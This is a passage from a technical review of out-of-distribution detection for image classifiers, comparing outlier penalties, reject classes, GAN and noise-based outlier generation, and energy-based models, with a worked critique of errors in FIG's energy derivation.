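Accuracy changed little in experiments that took outliers from other datasets. Lee and colleagues' penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 80.14% to 80.56% with one network and lowered it from 76.58% to 76.18% with another. Hendrycks and colleagues chose β to keep the effect on accuracy negligible, and CIFAR-10 error rose from 5.16% to 5.27% after fine-tuning. The energy margin raised CIFAR-100 error from 24.04% to 24.58%. None of these experiments tests what happens when the outliers overlap heavily with the known classes, because most of the outliers were not images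 of those classes.

The penalty more often harms detection. If it lowers confidence on familiar images to the level of unfamiliar ones, a confidence threshold can no longer separate the two, even if the classifier labels every familiar image correctly.

### Far from the outliers

Vernekar and colleagues object that a penalty on outliers near the training data may leave confidence high further away, whereas Lee and colleagues had hoped that low confidence around the edge of the data would spread outwards. A uniform output at one point only requires the logits to be equal there, so they can differ again further out.

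The small two-class network from the discussion of ReLU units shows how a network can satisfy the penalty at one point and stay overconfident farther out. Its logits were f_A(x) = max(0, x) and f_B(x) = 3·max(0, x − 2), with training data near x = 2 and x = 4. Suppose we penalise the network's confidence on an outlier at x = 6, where the logits are 6 and 12. The network can satisfy the penalty by subtracting 6·max(0, x − 5) from f_B, which makes both logits 6 at that point and changes nothing at the training data. But at x = 10 the logits are now 10 and −6, so the network is almost certain of class A, whereas before the change it was almost certain of class B.

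Vernekar and colleagues recommend adding a "reject" class instead and training it on the outliers. Very far from the data, a ReLU network becomes confident in whichever class has the steepest logit. If the reject class has the steepest logit in every direction, this confidence is harmless because the network rejects the input. In the small network, we could leave f_A and f_B unchanged and add a reject logit of 20·max(0, x − 5). At x = 6, the reject logit is 20 and class B's is 12. At x = 10, they are 100 and 24.

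Beyond the outliers, a reject class has an advantage over a uniform target. Cross-entropy keeps widening the reject class's lead at the outliers, and that lead tends to keep growing further out. A uniform target requires the logits to stay balanced, which nothing enforces beyond the outliers. But a reject class still depends on where the outliers are. To the left of zero in the example, where there were no outliers, all three logits are zero, so the reject class gets a probability of only one third. Vernekar and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the reject class will get the highest probability everywhere.

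A two-dimensional test of the idea used ID data from two round Gaussian clusters centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). Anything more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as OOD. The test outliers were spread evenly over a square from −50 to 50 in each direction.

- **Training outliers close to the clusters.** The network with the uniform target was highly confident on many distant test points. The network with a reject class correctly rejected them. Changing the number of hidden units or the input dimension gave similar results, and so did sigmoid units, though less extremely.
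- **Training outliers spread over the whole square.** Both networks separated ID from OOD points well, with no clear winner.

So the advantage of the reject class disappeared once the outliers covered the region in which the networks were tested.

Lee and colleagues had run a very similar experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also used two Gaussian clusters, the same large square, a network of the same size and the uniform target. When they spread 100 outliers over the whole square, the network stayed overconfident in places near the clusters. When they confined the 100 outliers to a smaller square, from −20 to 20, confidence was low everywhere except on the clusters. Plausibly, outliers that fill a smaller square constrain the network over a wider area than outliers placed along the edges of the clusters. Both results are illustrations in two dimensions, whereas images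 have thousands of dimensions.

### Reject class or uniform target?

On images, the early evidence favoured the uniform target. Lee and colleagues compared the two with SVHN images as the training outliers. (Their text names SVHN as the ID dataset, but the figures match their CIFAR-10 classifier.) Both methods detected more than 99% of SVHN test images while accepting 95% of ID images. On kinds of outlier that they had not trained on, the AUROC values were:

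| Test outliers | Reject class | Uniform target | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 5.2 | 31.8 | 39.6 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 5.6 | 34.8 | 40.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 14.1 | 10.2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a reject class overfits to the outliers it was trained on. The table supports this, but the uniform target also did badly. Every value is below 50%, which is worse than guessing, and ordinary training did better than either method on both sets of photographs. House numbers were a poor substitute for other unfamiliar images. Vernekar and colleagues similarly reply that the reject class may have done badly because the outliers did not follow the edges of the ID data well.

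Hendrycks and colleagues used a much more varied set of real images as outliers. They also found classifiers with a reject class less competitive, but give no figures for the comparison. Vernekar and colleagues accept this as evidence for the uniform target in that setting. Their own argument is no reason to prefer either method when outliers are not confined to the edge of the data.

They also concede, as Hein and colleagues do, that the argument about infinitely distant inputs does not directly apply to images. Images occupy a bounded space, which outliers can at least try to cover. FIG's samples start from random pixels across the whole valid range, so the objection applies less directly to FIG than to Lee and colleagues' generator, which is designed to produce samples at the edge of the data.

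Bitterwolf and colleagues explain why the choice may matter less than the early comparisons suggested. They work out what each method would learn with unlimited data, wherever training inputs can occur. A reject class learns r(x), the probability that an input is ID. The energy margin gives the same ranking of inputs: with margins of −23 and −5, the ideal negative energy is 5 + 18r(x), which runs from 5 for a certain outlier to 23 for a certain ID input. Confidence under the uniform target follows a different formula:

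confidence = r(x)[max_y p_ID(y | x) − 1/C] + 1/C

The confidence score combines doubt about whether the input is familiar with doubt about which class it belongs to. With ten classes, a familiar but ambiguous image, with r(x) = 0.95 and a leading class probability of 0.5, gets a confidence of 0.48. A more suspicious image, with r(x) = 0.6 and a leading class probability of 0.99, gets 0.63. A reject class would rank these two images the other way round, which is better if the test outliers resemble the training outliers. If they don't, r(x) may be misleading, and the extra information about the classes can help.

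Changing the detection score can also improve results without changing the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues trained with the uniform target, then scored images by the penalty itself, cross-entropy to uniform, instead of by confidence. This score uses all the class probabilities rather than only the largest. The change raised average AUROC from 92.18% to 95.45% for a Tiny ImageNet classifier and from 87.89% to 88.46% for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with no further training.

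## Generating samples with a trained network or by search from noise

The penalty requires outliers, but a classifier's training set contains none. Three early designs generate different kinds of outliers to train on. The first produces samples at the edge of the training data, the second produces samples on which the classifier is confident, and the third uses noise. FIG starts from noise, like the third, and searches for inputs that the classifier labels confidently, like the second.

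### A GAN that samples the edge of the data

In a GAN, the generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into a sample G(z), and the GAN's discriminator D outputs the probability that a sample is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

average over real examples of log D(x) + average over generated samples of log(1 − D(G(z)))

D gets better at telling real samples from generated ones, and G gets better at producing samples that D classifies as real. Ideally, the generated samples end up following the distribution of the training data, and D outputs 0.5 for every sample.

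An ordinary GAN therefore imitates the training data, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted samples just outside it, in the hope that low confidence there would spread outwards. Their solution, the joint confidence loss, trains the classifier and the GAN together on one objective:

average over ID examples of [−log p(y | x) + log D(x)] + average over generated samples of [β KL(U ‖ p) + log(1 − D(G(z)))]

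The generator's loss adds only a KL term to the usual GAN loss, the same uniformity penalty used to train the classifier. Because the classifier is confident on typical training images, the KL term pushes generated samples away from them, while the GAN term pulls samples back towards the data. Together, the two terms should produce samples at the sparse outer edge of the data.

Training repeats three updates, each on a fresh batch:

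1. Update D to give real examples a higher probability of being real and generated samples a lower one.
2. Update G to make its samples look more real to D and to lower the classifier's confidence on them.
3. Update the classifier to label ID examples correctly and to give the generated samples nearly equal class probabilities.

Lee and colleagues argue that this procedure must converge because it steadily lowers the objective. The argument fails because step 1 raises the objective. GAN training is also known for failing to converge.

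We can work out where the samples would go if D were perfect and the classifier stayed fixed. Write p_in(x) and p_G(x) for the densities of real and generated samples, and K(x) for KL(U ‖ p) at x. A perfect D outputs p_in / (p_in + p_G). Substituting this into the generator's loss and differentiating with respect to p_G(x) gives log[p_G / (p_in + p_G)] + βK. At the minimum this has the same value wherever the generator places samples, so

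p_G(x) / [p_in(x) + p_G(x)] = c · exp(−βK(x)),

where the constant c makes the generated density add up to one.

Suppose 90% of the training data lie in a core where a ten-class classifier has a confidence of 0.999, which makes K about 5.9. The other 10% lie at an edge where the class probabilities are equal and K is zero. With β = 1, the formula places 99.8% of the generated samples at the edge. With β = 0.1, it places only 33% there and 67% in the core. In either case, regions with no data get no samples. The design can work as intended, but at a low β most of the "outliers" would be typical training images. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar objection, that samples on the border of the data may not be out-of-distribution (OOD).

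### Results, and what tuning contributed

Lee and colleagues tested the method with a 13-layer convolutional classifier. The table shows AUROC and the share of OOD images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images (100% minus FPR95).

| Training data | OOD images | Detected, ordinary training | Detected, joint GAN | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, joint GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
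| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 25.4 | 46.6 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6 | 35.0 | 39.6 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 39.1 | 40.7 | 75.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 90.1 | 62.6 | 97.6 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 98.9 | 61.8 | 99.6 |

Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 80.14% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10 and falling by 0.01 points on SVHN. The generated samples also worked better than real outliers in one respect, since the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with SVHN images as outliers detected only 10.5% of LSUN images. Samples from an ordinary GAN helped in some cases, but always less than samples from the edge-seeking GAN.

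The gains are large, but Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier started from an AUROC below 50%, whereas the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark averaged around 90%. Even after training with the GAN, it was well below that level, although the two evaluations used different test images.

The tuning also favoured the method. Lee and colleagues, like Liang and colleagues with ODIN, set aside 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and used them to choose among 126 combinations of penalty weight, batch size and learning rate. They then reported the best test result for each method.

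Hendrycks and colleagues reran the published code with its default settings and used a single model for all the OOD datasets. On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate (the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images) from 32.3% to 37.3%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 67.2% to 69.3% and the false-alarm rate barely changed. They left out larger images because this type of GAN could not generate them reliably.

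Zhao and colleagues, who used the method as a competitor to FIG, also fixed its settings in advance. They trained four architectures on each of three datasets. Compared with their standard classifiers, the joint GAN raised average AUROC in seven of the twelve cases and lowered it in five, for a mean gain of about 0.6 points. One architecture, ShuffleNetV2, got worse on all three datasets. The method also seems to have lowered accuracy, since on CIFAR-100 mean AUROC rose slightly while the harmonic mean of AUROC and accuracy fell. People who test a rival method have little reason to tune it well, but these results agree with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that most of the gain disappears without tuning on the test distributions.

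### How much of the edge the GAN reaches

This may be partly because the samples cover too little of the edge of the data. Lee and colleagues had illustrated their generator on two Gaussian clusters, where its samples formed a neat border around the data. But for that illustration they first trained the classifier to be uncertain on outliers spread over a square around the clusters, and only then trained the GAN, instead of training the two together. Vernekar and colleagues point out that the classifier had already learned what the GAN's samples were supposed to teach it.

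They therefore trained the two together from scratch on two-dimensional data. Even after much tuning, the generated samples lay close to the data but along only part of the boundary, and they varied too little to improve detection much. They argue that a GAN that cannot surround two clusters in a plane is even less likely to surround a set of images with thousands of dimensions.

Their explanation is that a loss that favours uncertain regions does not make the generator cover all of them. The formula above suggests how this can get worse during training. Suppose the edge from the earlier example has two halves, each with 5% of the data. The classifier is already uniform on the first half, but has a confidence of 0.975 on the second, where K is therefore about 3. With β = 1, the first half receives 99.5% of the generated samples and the second about 0.25%. The penalty then applies almost entirely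 where the classifier is already uncertain, so the classifier stays confident on the second half. A classifier already trained to be uncertain all around the data does not have this problem, which would explain the neat border in Lee and colleagues' illustration.

To make the generated samples more varied, Lee and colleagues tried an extra term that penalises them for resembling one another. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the term raised the share of LSUN images detected from 39.1% to 49.1%, but lowered the share of SVHN images detected from 25.4% to 13.2%. They considered the benefit too small and uneven to make the term a standard part of the method.

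### Covering the edge without a GAN

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) replaces the GAN with a more systematic way of covering the edge of the training data. It assumes the manifold hypothesis, that real images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An out-of-distribution input can then lie either off this surface or on it but outside the region where the training images lie.

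A conditional variational autoencoder models the surface. Its encoder h compresses an image into a few numbers, its decoder g rebuilds the image from them, and both networks also receive the class label. For images of handwritten digits, h compresses the 784 pixels into eight numbers.

Samples off the surface come from the decoder's Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the rebuilt pixels with respect to the eight numbers. Its columns point along the surface. Any vector v at right angles to all of them, so that Jᵀv = 0, points away from it. The method picks a random v of length 1 and adds a multiple of it to a training image:

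x̃ = x + bv, with b drawn at random between 0.1 and 1

Suppose the decoder is g(z) = (z, z²), which traces a parabola in two dimensions. At z = 1 the point is (1, 1) and the Jacobian is (1, 2), so the unit normal v is (−0.89, 0.45). Moving a distance b = 0.5 along v gives the outlier (0.55, 1.22), which lies off the curve.

To generate samples on the surface, the method fits a Gaussian to the encoder's outputs for each class, finds the ellipsoid that contains 95% of the training images, and decodes points from its surface. The classifier learns to assign both kinds of sample to a reject class.

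The table gives AUROC for three kinds of training. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing. The joint GAN is the method of Lee and colleagues.

| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary training | Joint GAN | Autoencoder samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 93.6 | 93.0 | 99.6 |
| Clothing | Digits | 70.6 | 67.0 | 98.7 |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 93.8 |
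| Clothing, five classes | Clothing, the other five | 80.1 | 89.5 | 92.5 |

The autoencoder samples beat the GAN in all four rows, and Vernekar and colleagues take this as evidence that their samples cover the edge better. But their classifier has a reject class while the GAN's has a uniform target, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the generator. They chose their settings using one OOD dataset for each kind of training data, and the one for clothing was handwritten letters, which look much like the digits in the second row. The last two rows are the hardest test because the unfamiliar images come from the same dataset as the familiar ones. In those rows, the samples helped with clothing but not with digits.

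The samples that leave the surface are also very close to real images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of length 1 spread over 784 pixels changes a typical pixel by less than 0.04. Most of the change is in the background, so these outliers are digits with faint noise around them. A classifier that learns to reject them may also reject a slightly noisy photograph of a familiar object, which most benchmarks count as in-distribution.

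Another obstacle is the number of directions off the surface. When eight numbers describe a 784-pixel image, there are 776 independent directions at every training image, and covering them all would take a great many samples. Vernekar and colleagues found that a few were enough in practice, but they tested only small greyscale images.

### Reversing the generator's sign

Lee and colleagues' objective has a deeper problem that better coverage of the edge does not fix. Detection fails when the classifier is highly confident on unfamiliar inputs, but the generator's loss rises with the classifier's confidence, so training pushes the generator away from the inputs that cause the errors. The samples it is pushed towards also do little to train the classifier, because the penalty's gradient vanishes once the class probabilities are equal.

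Sricharan and Srivastava kept the same components but reversed the generator's goal. In their method, ConfGAN, the classifier still lowers the joint objective, but the generator now raises it. It therefore raises both of these terms:

- β KL(p ‖ U), which is large when the classifier is confident about the sample
- log(1 − D(G(z))), which is large when the GAN's discriminator recognises the sample as generated

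The generator is trained to produce samples that the classifier treats as familiar and D classifies as fake. The classifier is then trained to be less confident on these samples, so the generator has to produce different ones. Both terms are necessary because the generator could satisfy the first alone by copying training images, on which the classifier should be confident.

Nothing in this objective keeps the samples close to the data. In an ordinary GAN, the generator is trained to produce samples that D classifies as real, which pulls them towards real images. In ConfGAN, G and D are trained to maximise the same objective, so G is pushed away from real images. This push weakens with distance. The second term is −0.69 when D gives a sample a 50% chance of being real, −0.01 when D gives it a 1% chance, and can never exceed zero. Once D gives a sample almost no chance of being real, only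 the classifier's confidence matters, and the sample can lie anywhere. Any remaining resemblance to the data must come from the generator network, which can produce only some kinds of image, and from the classifier, which may respond most strongly to pieces of familiar objects.

In practice, the samples do bear some resemblance to the training data. With a classifier of handwritten characters, Sricharan and Srivastava found that the edge-seeking GAN produced complete characters, much like the training data, while ConfGAN produced well-defined but incomplete ones. A classifier could plausibly label a fragment of a letter confidently when it should not.

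On that task, with clothing images as the OOD inputs, ConfGAN clearly beat the edge-seeking GAN and came close to a classifier trained on the clothing images themselves. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on SVHN, ImageNet and LSUN images, ConfGAN's AUROC was on average about 12 points higher than the edge-seeking GAN's.

This supports the idea of searching for confident samples, but the evidence is limited. It comes from a short workshop paper with two experiments, which measured detection but not classification accuracy. The paper also compares against a method whose results depend heavily on tuning.

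The objective also has no term that rewards variety. For a fixed classifier and a fixed D, the generator does best by repeatedly producing the single highest-scoring sample. Variety can only come from the classifier's updates, which keep changing which sample scores highest.

### Noise, and search near noise

Hein and colleagues used random noise instead of a generator network. They wanted outliers that certainly do not belong to the training distribution, and the chance that random noise forms a recognisable cat is practically zero. Penalising the classifier's confidence on noise should therefore not lower its confidence on real images.

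They make half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half by drawing every pixel uniformly at random. They then blur each image, because photographs vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, and stretch its contrast back to the full range. In the simpler version of their method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), these noise images make up half of every training batch, and the loss penalises the classifier's log-confidence on them.

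A classifier trained with CEDA can learn to be uncertain on noise but remain confident on images very close to it. Hein and colleagues' stricter version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore applies the penalty at the most confident point near each noise image. ACET searches for that point in 40 gradient steps, each changing pixels by up to 0.0075, so the search can just reach the limit of 0.3 per pixel. ACET produced the noise-trained networks in the scaling experiment described earlier.

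The table shows AUROC for CIFAR-10 classifiers. "Adversarial noise" is noise that Hein and colleagues altered to raise confidence, using 200 search steps instead of 40.

| OOD images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
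| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |

The last two rows show why the search matters. CEDA separated plain noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but its average confidence on noise rose from 10% to 98.5% after the alterations. ACET's average confidence on altered noise was only 11.2%, even though the test search was five times as long as the one in training. Neither method increased test error, which was 8.87% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET.

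For real photographs, the benefit depends on the subject. With ACET, average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, while on CIFAR-100 images it stayed at 76.4%. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure resembles the training data. House numbers are often blurry and have little texture, so smoothed noise may be a fair substitute for them, but it lacks the features that distinguish a fox from a dog.

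Classifiers trained on house numbers (SVHN) gained more consistently. ACET raised their AUROC from 93.8% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 images and from 94.5% to 99.7% on photographs of classrooms. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned classifiers on plain Gaussian noise. Averaged over four architectures, AUROC rose by 3.7 points for SVHN classifiers but fell by 1.3 points for CIFAR-10 and by 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

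The kind of noise also matters. When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020), which shares two authors with the earlier work on CEDA and ACET, replaces noise with a large collection of photographs as the main source of outliers. It still aims for low confidence near outliers as well. In one of its examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on such photographs was properly uncertain about a chimpanzee, but became overconfident after changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel. ACET stayed uncertain in the same test, but it offers no guarantee, because a search by gradient steps can miss the most confident point. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained classifiers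 to lower a calculated upper limit on confidence across the whole neighbourhood. For the chimpanzee, the confidence of one of these classifiers could not exceed 22.7% anywhere within that range.

### Where each design expects unfamiliar inputs

Each method makes a bet about where unfamiliar inputs lie, and each bet can fail in its own way.

| Method | Where it places outliers | What it can miss |
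|---|---|---|
| Joint GAN | At the edge of the data, where the classifier is already uncertain | Parts of the edge that the GAN does not reach, and confident predictions further out |
| Autoencoder samples | Just off the surface of the data, and at its outer limit | Inputs far from the data, if rejection does not spread outwards |
| ConfGAN | Wherever the classifier is confident and the GAN's discriminator sees a fake | Confident predictions on images that the generator cannot produce |
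| CEDA | On smoothed noise | Images close to the noise, and photographs of new objects |
| ACET | At the most confident point found near smoothed noise | Photographs of new objects |

In principle, samples near the data should help most with near OOD images, where noise does not help. The two GAN papers do not test this properly, because neither evaluates its CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100. The best evidence is the autoencoder's results on digits and clothing, which are mixed.

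Searching for confident samples makes a weaker assumption, because the classifier's confidence determines which inputs need correcting. But ConfGAN can find only images that its generator can produce, and training that generator means training two extra networks. ACET needs neither network, because it follows the classifier's gradients, but it cannot change any pixel by more than 0.3 from its value in the initial noise.

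## Turning the classifier into its own generator

FIG uses the classifier itself as the generator to search for confident mistakes, which avoids ConfGAN's extra networks and ACET's limit on pixel changes. The classifier's logits define an energy for every possible image, and a sampler looks for images with low energy. This implicit generator has no parameters of its own and needs no training, so its samples depend heavily on the formula for the energy.

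### Energy-based models

An energy-based model gives each input x a number E(x), its energy, and converts energies into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Lower energy means higher density. The constant Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all inputs, which makes the total probability one. Almost any function can serve as E, including a neural network. But Z is practically impossible to compute for images. Even a small CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and the integral covers every combination of them.

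Many calculations don't need Z. An input with energy 1 is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as an input with energy 3, whatever Z is. Z also drops out of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x, and FIG's sampler needs only that gradient.

To fit an energy-based model to data, one changes its parameters θ to raise log p(x) on training examples. The gradient is

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = average over the model's own samples x′ of ∂E(x′)/∂θ − ∂E(x)/∂θ.

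Training therefore lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples that the model generates. FIG skips this step.

### Reading a density from the logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that a classifier's logits already define an energy-based model. They call it a joint energy-based model, or JEM, because it starts from the joint density of an image and its label:

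p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Summing over the classes gives a density for the image alone. Its energy is the one that Liu and colleagues later used for their detection score and margin penalty:

E(x) = −log[exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_C(x))].

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the usual softmax probabilities, so the classifier's predictions do not change.

Unlike softmax, this density depends on the overall level of the logits. Raising logits of 4, 2 and 0 to 14, 12 and 10 multiplies the density by exp(10), or about 22,000. In Liu and colleagues' example, the classifier was almost equally confident on two images, but the energy was −11.19 for the familiar picture and −7.11 for the house number, which makes the familiar picture's density 59 times higher.

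For an ordinary classifier, this density does not estimate how common an image is in the training data. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes the density but not the cross-entropy loss, so nothing in training fits the density to the data. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore train JEM on both parts of log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x), using the usual cross-entropy loss for the first and the gradient above for the second. JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Most of the gap came from removing batch normalisation, since an ordinary classifier without it reached 93.6%.

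Cross-entropy does not depend on the overall level of the logits, but ordinary training does restrict that level. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is p_k for each wrong class k and p_y − 1 for the correct class y. Liu and colleagues point out that a training step therefore raises the correct logit and lowers the others. The gradients sum to zero across the classes.

The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features plus a constant. Under plain gradient descent, the changes to the classes' weights cancel out, so the sum of the weights across classes stays at its random starting value. Weight decay shrinks this sum towards zero. The logits therefore add up to roughly zero for most images, so one logit can be large only if others are negative.

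### How well JEM's density detects unfamiliar inputs

If JEM's density estimates are accurate, they should be low for unfamiliar images. Grathwohl and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and compared JEM with Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities. The table gives AUROC in percent. CelebA contains photographs of faces.

| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
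| Glow, density | 5 | 55 | 57 |
| JEM, density | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| JEM, density gradient | 83 | 82 | 79 |
| JEM, confidence | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 93 | 85 | 62 |

Glow almost always gave SVHN house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. JEM's density was much better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but on SVHN and CIFAR-100 it was still far behind an ordinary classifier's confidence.

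A point can have a high density and still be an unlikely sample if the density around it is very low. The log-density changes quickly near such an isolated peak, so Grathwohl and colleagues introduced a score based on the density gradient, taking a steep gradient as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This score worked better than JEM's density, but no better than JEM's confidence.

*Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation* (Knopov, 2026) replicated JEM and matched its accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost exactly, but found that the density was worse at detecting SVHN. At the last stable checkpoints of two training runs that differed only in their random seed, the AUROC was 56.8% and 60.8%, compared with the original 67%. Both runs were below 50% early in training, and one fell from 56.8% back to 49.7% within ten epochs (passes through the training data). JEM's density is therefore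 an unreliable detector of SVHN's house numbers, even when the model's classification accuracy is normal.

The same formula works much better on a classifier not trained as a density model. Liu and colleagues' energy score had an AUROC of 90.96% on SVHN with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The networks also differ, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap, but it could contribute through its effect on the sum of the logits. In an ordinary classifier the sum stays near zero, so the energy is low mainly when one or a few logits stand out. JEM's extra training term can move all the logits together, and the energy then also has to reflect how common an image's pixels are.

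Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, tested how much labels contribute by training energy-based models in three ways, each with and without a cross-entropy term. They measured average precision, which, like AUROC, is higher when ID and OOD inputs are better separated. Labels improved detection of natural OOD inputs, such as images from other datasets, by 29.61% on average, but worsened detection of noise, constant images and wrongly scaled inputs by 11.74%. The gain on natural inputs varied widely with the training data. On CIFAR-10, the changes for the three training methods were −10.82%, +7.33% and −1.16%, so most of the benefit came from models trained on clothing images and tables of measurements.

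The loss on artificial inputs arises because the density grew exponentially with distance from the training data as Elflein and colleagues gave cross-entropy more weight. In a ReLU network, logits eventually change linearly along a ray from the origin, so exp(f_y(x)) grows exponentially if the largest slope is positive. This is the density version of Hein and colleagues' result about confidence.

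Elflein and colleagues fitted the energy-based model to features from a trained classifier instead of to pixels, which improved detection of natural OOD inputs by 53.65% and of artificial ones by 10.98%. This suggests that pixel-level density models have trouble learning what an image shows.

*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) still lists better OOD detection among the reported benefits of joint training, but notes that researchers have tested JEMs almost exclusively on images. Elflein and colleagues' tests on tabular data are an exception.

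### FIG's target density

FIG uses its density to find training outliers and takes its detection score from the fine-tuned classifier's confidence. Its density therefore does not need to describe the training data. It should be high wherever the classifier is confident. Zhao and colleagues start from

q(x) ∝ c − H(x),

where H(x) is the entropy of the class probabilities and c is a constant of at least log C, which keeps the density from becoming negative. A confident input has an entropy near zero and gets the highest density. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with JEM, which they expect to generate images similar to the training data.

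Even if a sampler followed this density exactly, it would only weakly favour confidently classified inputs. With ten classes and c = 5, c − H(x) ranges from 2.70 for equal class probabilities to 5 for complete certainty. A confidently classified input is therefore at most 1.85 times as likely as a maximally uncertain one. If the classifier were confident on one in a million possible images, it would be confident on at most about two in a million samples. Setting c = log C strengthens the contrast, because maximally uncertain inputs then get zero density.

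Zhao and colleagues do not sample from this density directly. They consider it intractable because they have no analytic expression for the normalised distribution. But most energy-based models also lack one, and c − H(x) is easy to compute for any image. Setting E(x) = −log(c − H(x)) would give an energy-based model with exactly the intended density, and a gradient-based sampler would not need the normalising constant Z.

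### From entropy to FIG's energy

Instead, Zhao and colleagues look for an upper bound on c − H(x) and use the bound as the density. In their derivation, given below with the signs corrected, h is the sum of exp(f_y) and S is the sum of f_y exp(f_y), both over the classes.

1. Substitute the softmax formula into the entropy. This gives c − H(x) = S/h + log(exp(c)/h).
2. Use the inequality log u ≤ u/e on the second term. This gives c − H(x) ≤ [S + exp(c − 1)]/h.
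3. Write the right-hand side as exp(−A), where A = log h − log[S + exp(c − 1)]. A lower bound on A now gives an upper bound on c − H(x).
4. Replace log h by the sum of the logits, on the grounds that log h ≥ Σ f_y, and use log u ≤ u − 1 on the other logarithm. This gives A ≥ E(x) + 1 − exp(c − 1), with

E(x) = Σ f_y(x)[1 − exp(f_y(x))].

5. Substitute this back to get c − H(x) ≤ exp(−E(x)) × exp(exp(c − 1) − 1). The last factor is the same for every input, so drop it and sample from the density proportional to exp(−E(x)).

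The exponentials in E can overflow a computer's number range, so the method actually uses a rescaled energy:

Ê(x) = Σ (f_y(x)/c)[1 − exp(f_y(x)/c)], with c = 5

Dividing every logit by 5 changes the energy contribution of a logit of 20 from about −9.7 billion to −214. The division changes the shape of the density as well as its scale, much as ODIN's temperature changes the softmax probabilities.

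### Where the derivation fails

The inequality log h ≥ Σ f_y in step 4, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to Jensen's inequality, is false in general. With two logits of 5, log h is 5.69 and the sum is 10. Jensen's inequality implies that log h is at least the average of the logits plus log C, which is also 5.69 here.

The published derivation also gives the constant in step 4 the wrong sign, and a second error in the next step flips it back. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Methods for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023), repeats the false inequality and both errors.

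The final bound in step 5 is still true, for a reason unrelated to the steps before it. Each term of E has the form t[1 − exp(t)]. The bracket is negative when t is positive and positive when t is negative, so no term is ever above zero, and exp(−E(x)) is always at least 1. With c = 5, the constant factor is about 1.9 × 10²³, while c − H(x) is at most 5.

A bound this loose can't be used to identify which inputs have low entropy. The same inequality would hold if E(x) were minus the brightness of the image. The bound doesn't rise and fall with c − H(x), as it would have to for Zhao and colleagues to justify using it as the density.

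A two-class example is enough to show the mismatch. The table compares the intended density with the densities given by FIG's rescaled energy and JEM's energy. The densities are not normalised, so only ratios within a column are meaningful.

| Logits | Entropy | Target, 5 − H | FIG's rescaled energy | FIG's density | JEM's density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, −5 | 0.0005 | 5.00 | −2.35 | 10.5 | 148 |
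| 5, 5 | 0.693 | 4.31 | −3.44 | 31.1 | 297 |
| 0, 0 | 0.693 | 4.31 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −5, −5 | 0.693 | 4.31 | −1.26 | 3.5 | 0.013 |

The classifier gives nearly all its probability to one class for the first input and equal probability to every class for the second. The target density is higher for the first, but FIG's energy makes the second about three times as likely. The last three inputs have the same entropy and should have the same density, but FIG's densities for them differ by a factor of up to 31.

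When logits are large and positive, FIG's energy behaves much like JEM's, since both fall as any logit rises. The formula therefore does not establish Zhao and colleagues' claim that entropy makes FIG generate OOD images while JEM generates ID images. A more convincing difference is that JEM's training fits its density to real images, whereas FIG uses the logits of an ordinary classifier.

### Why the sampler can still find confident inputs

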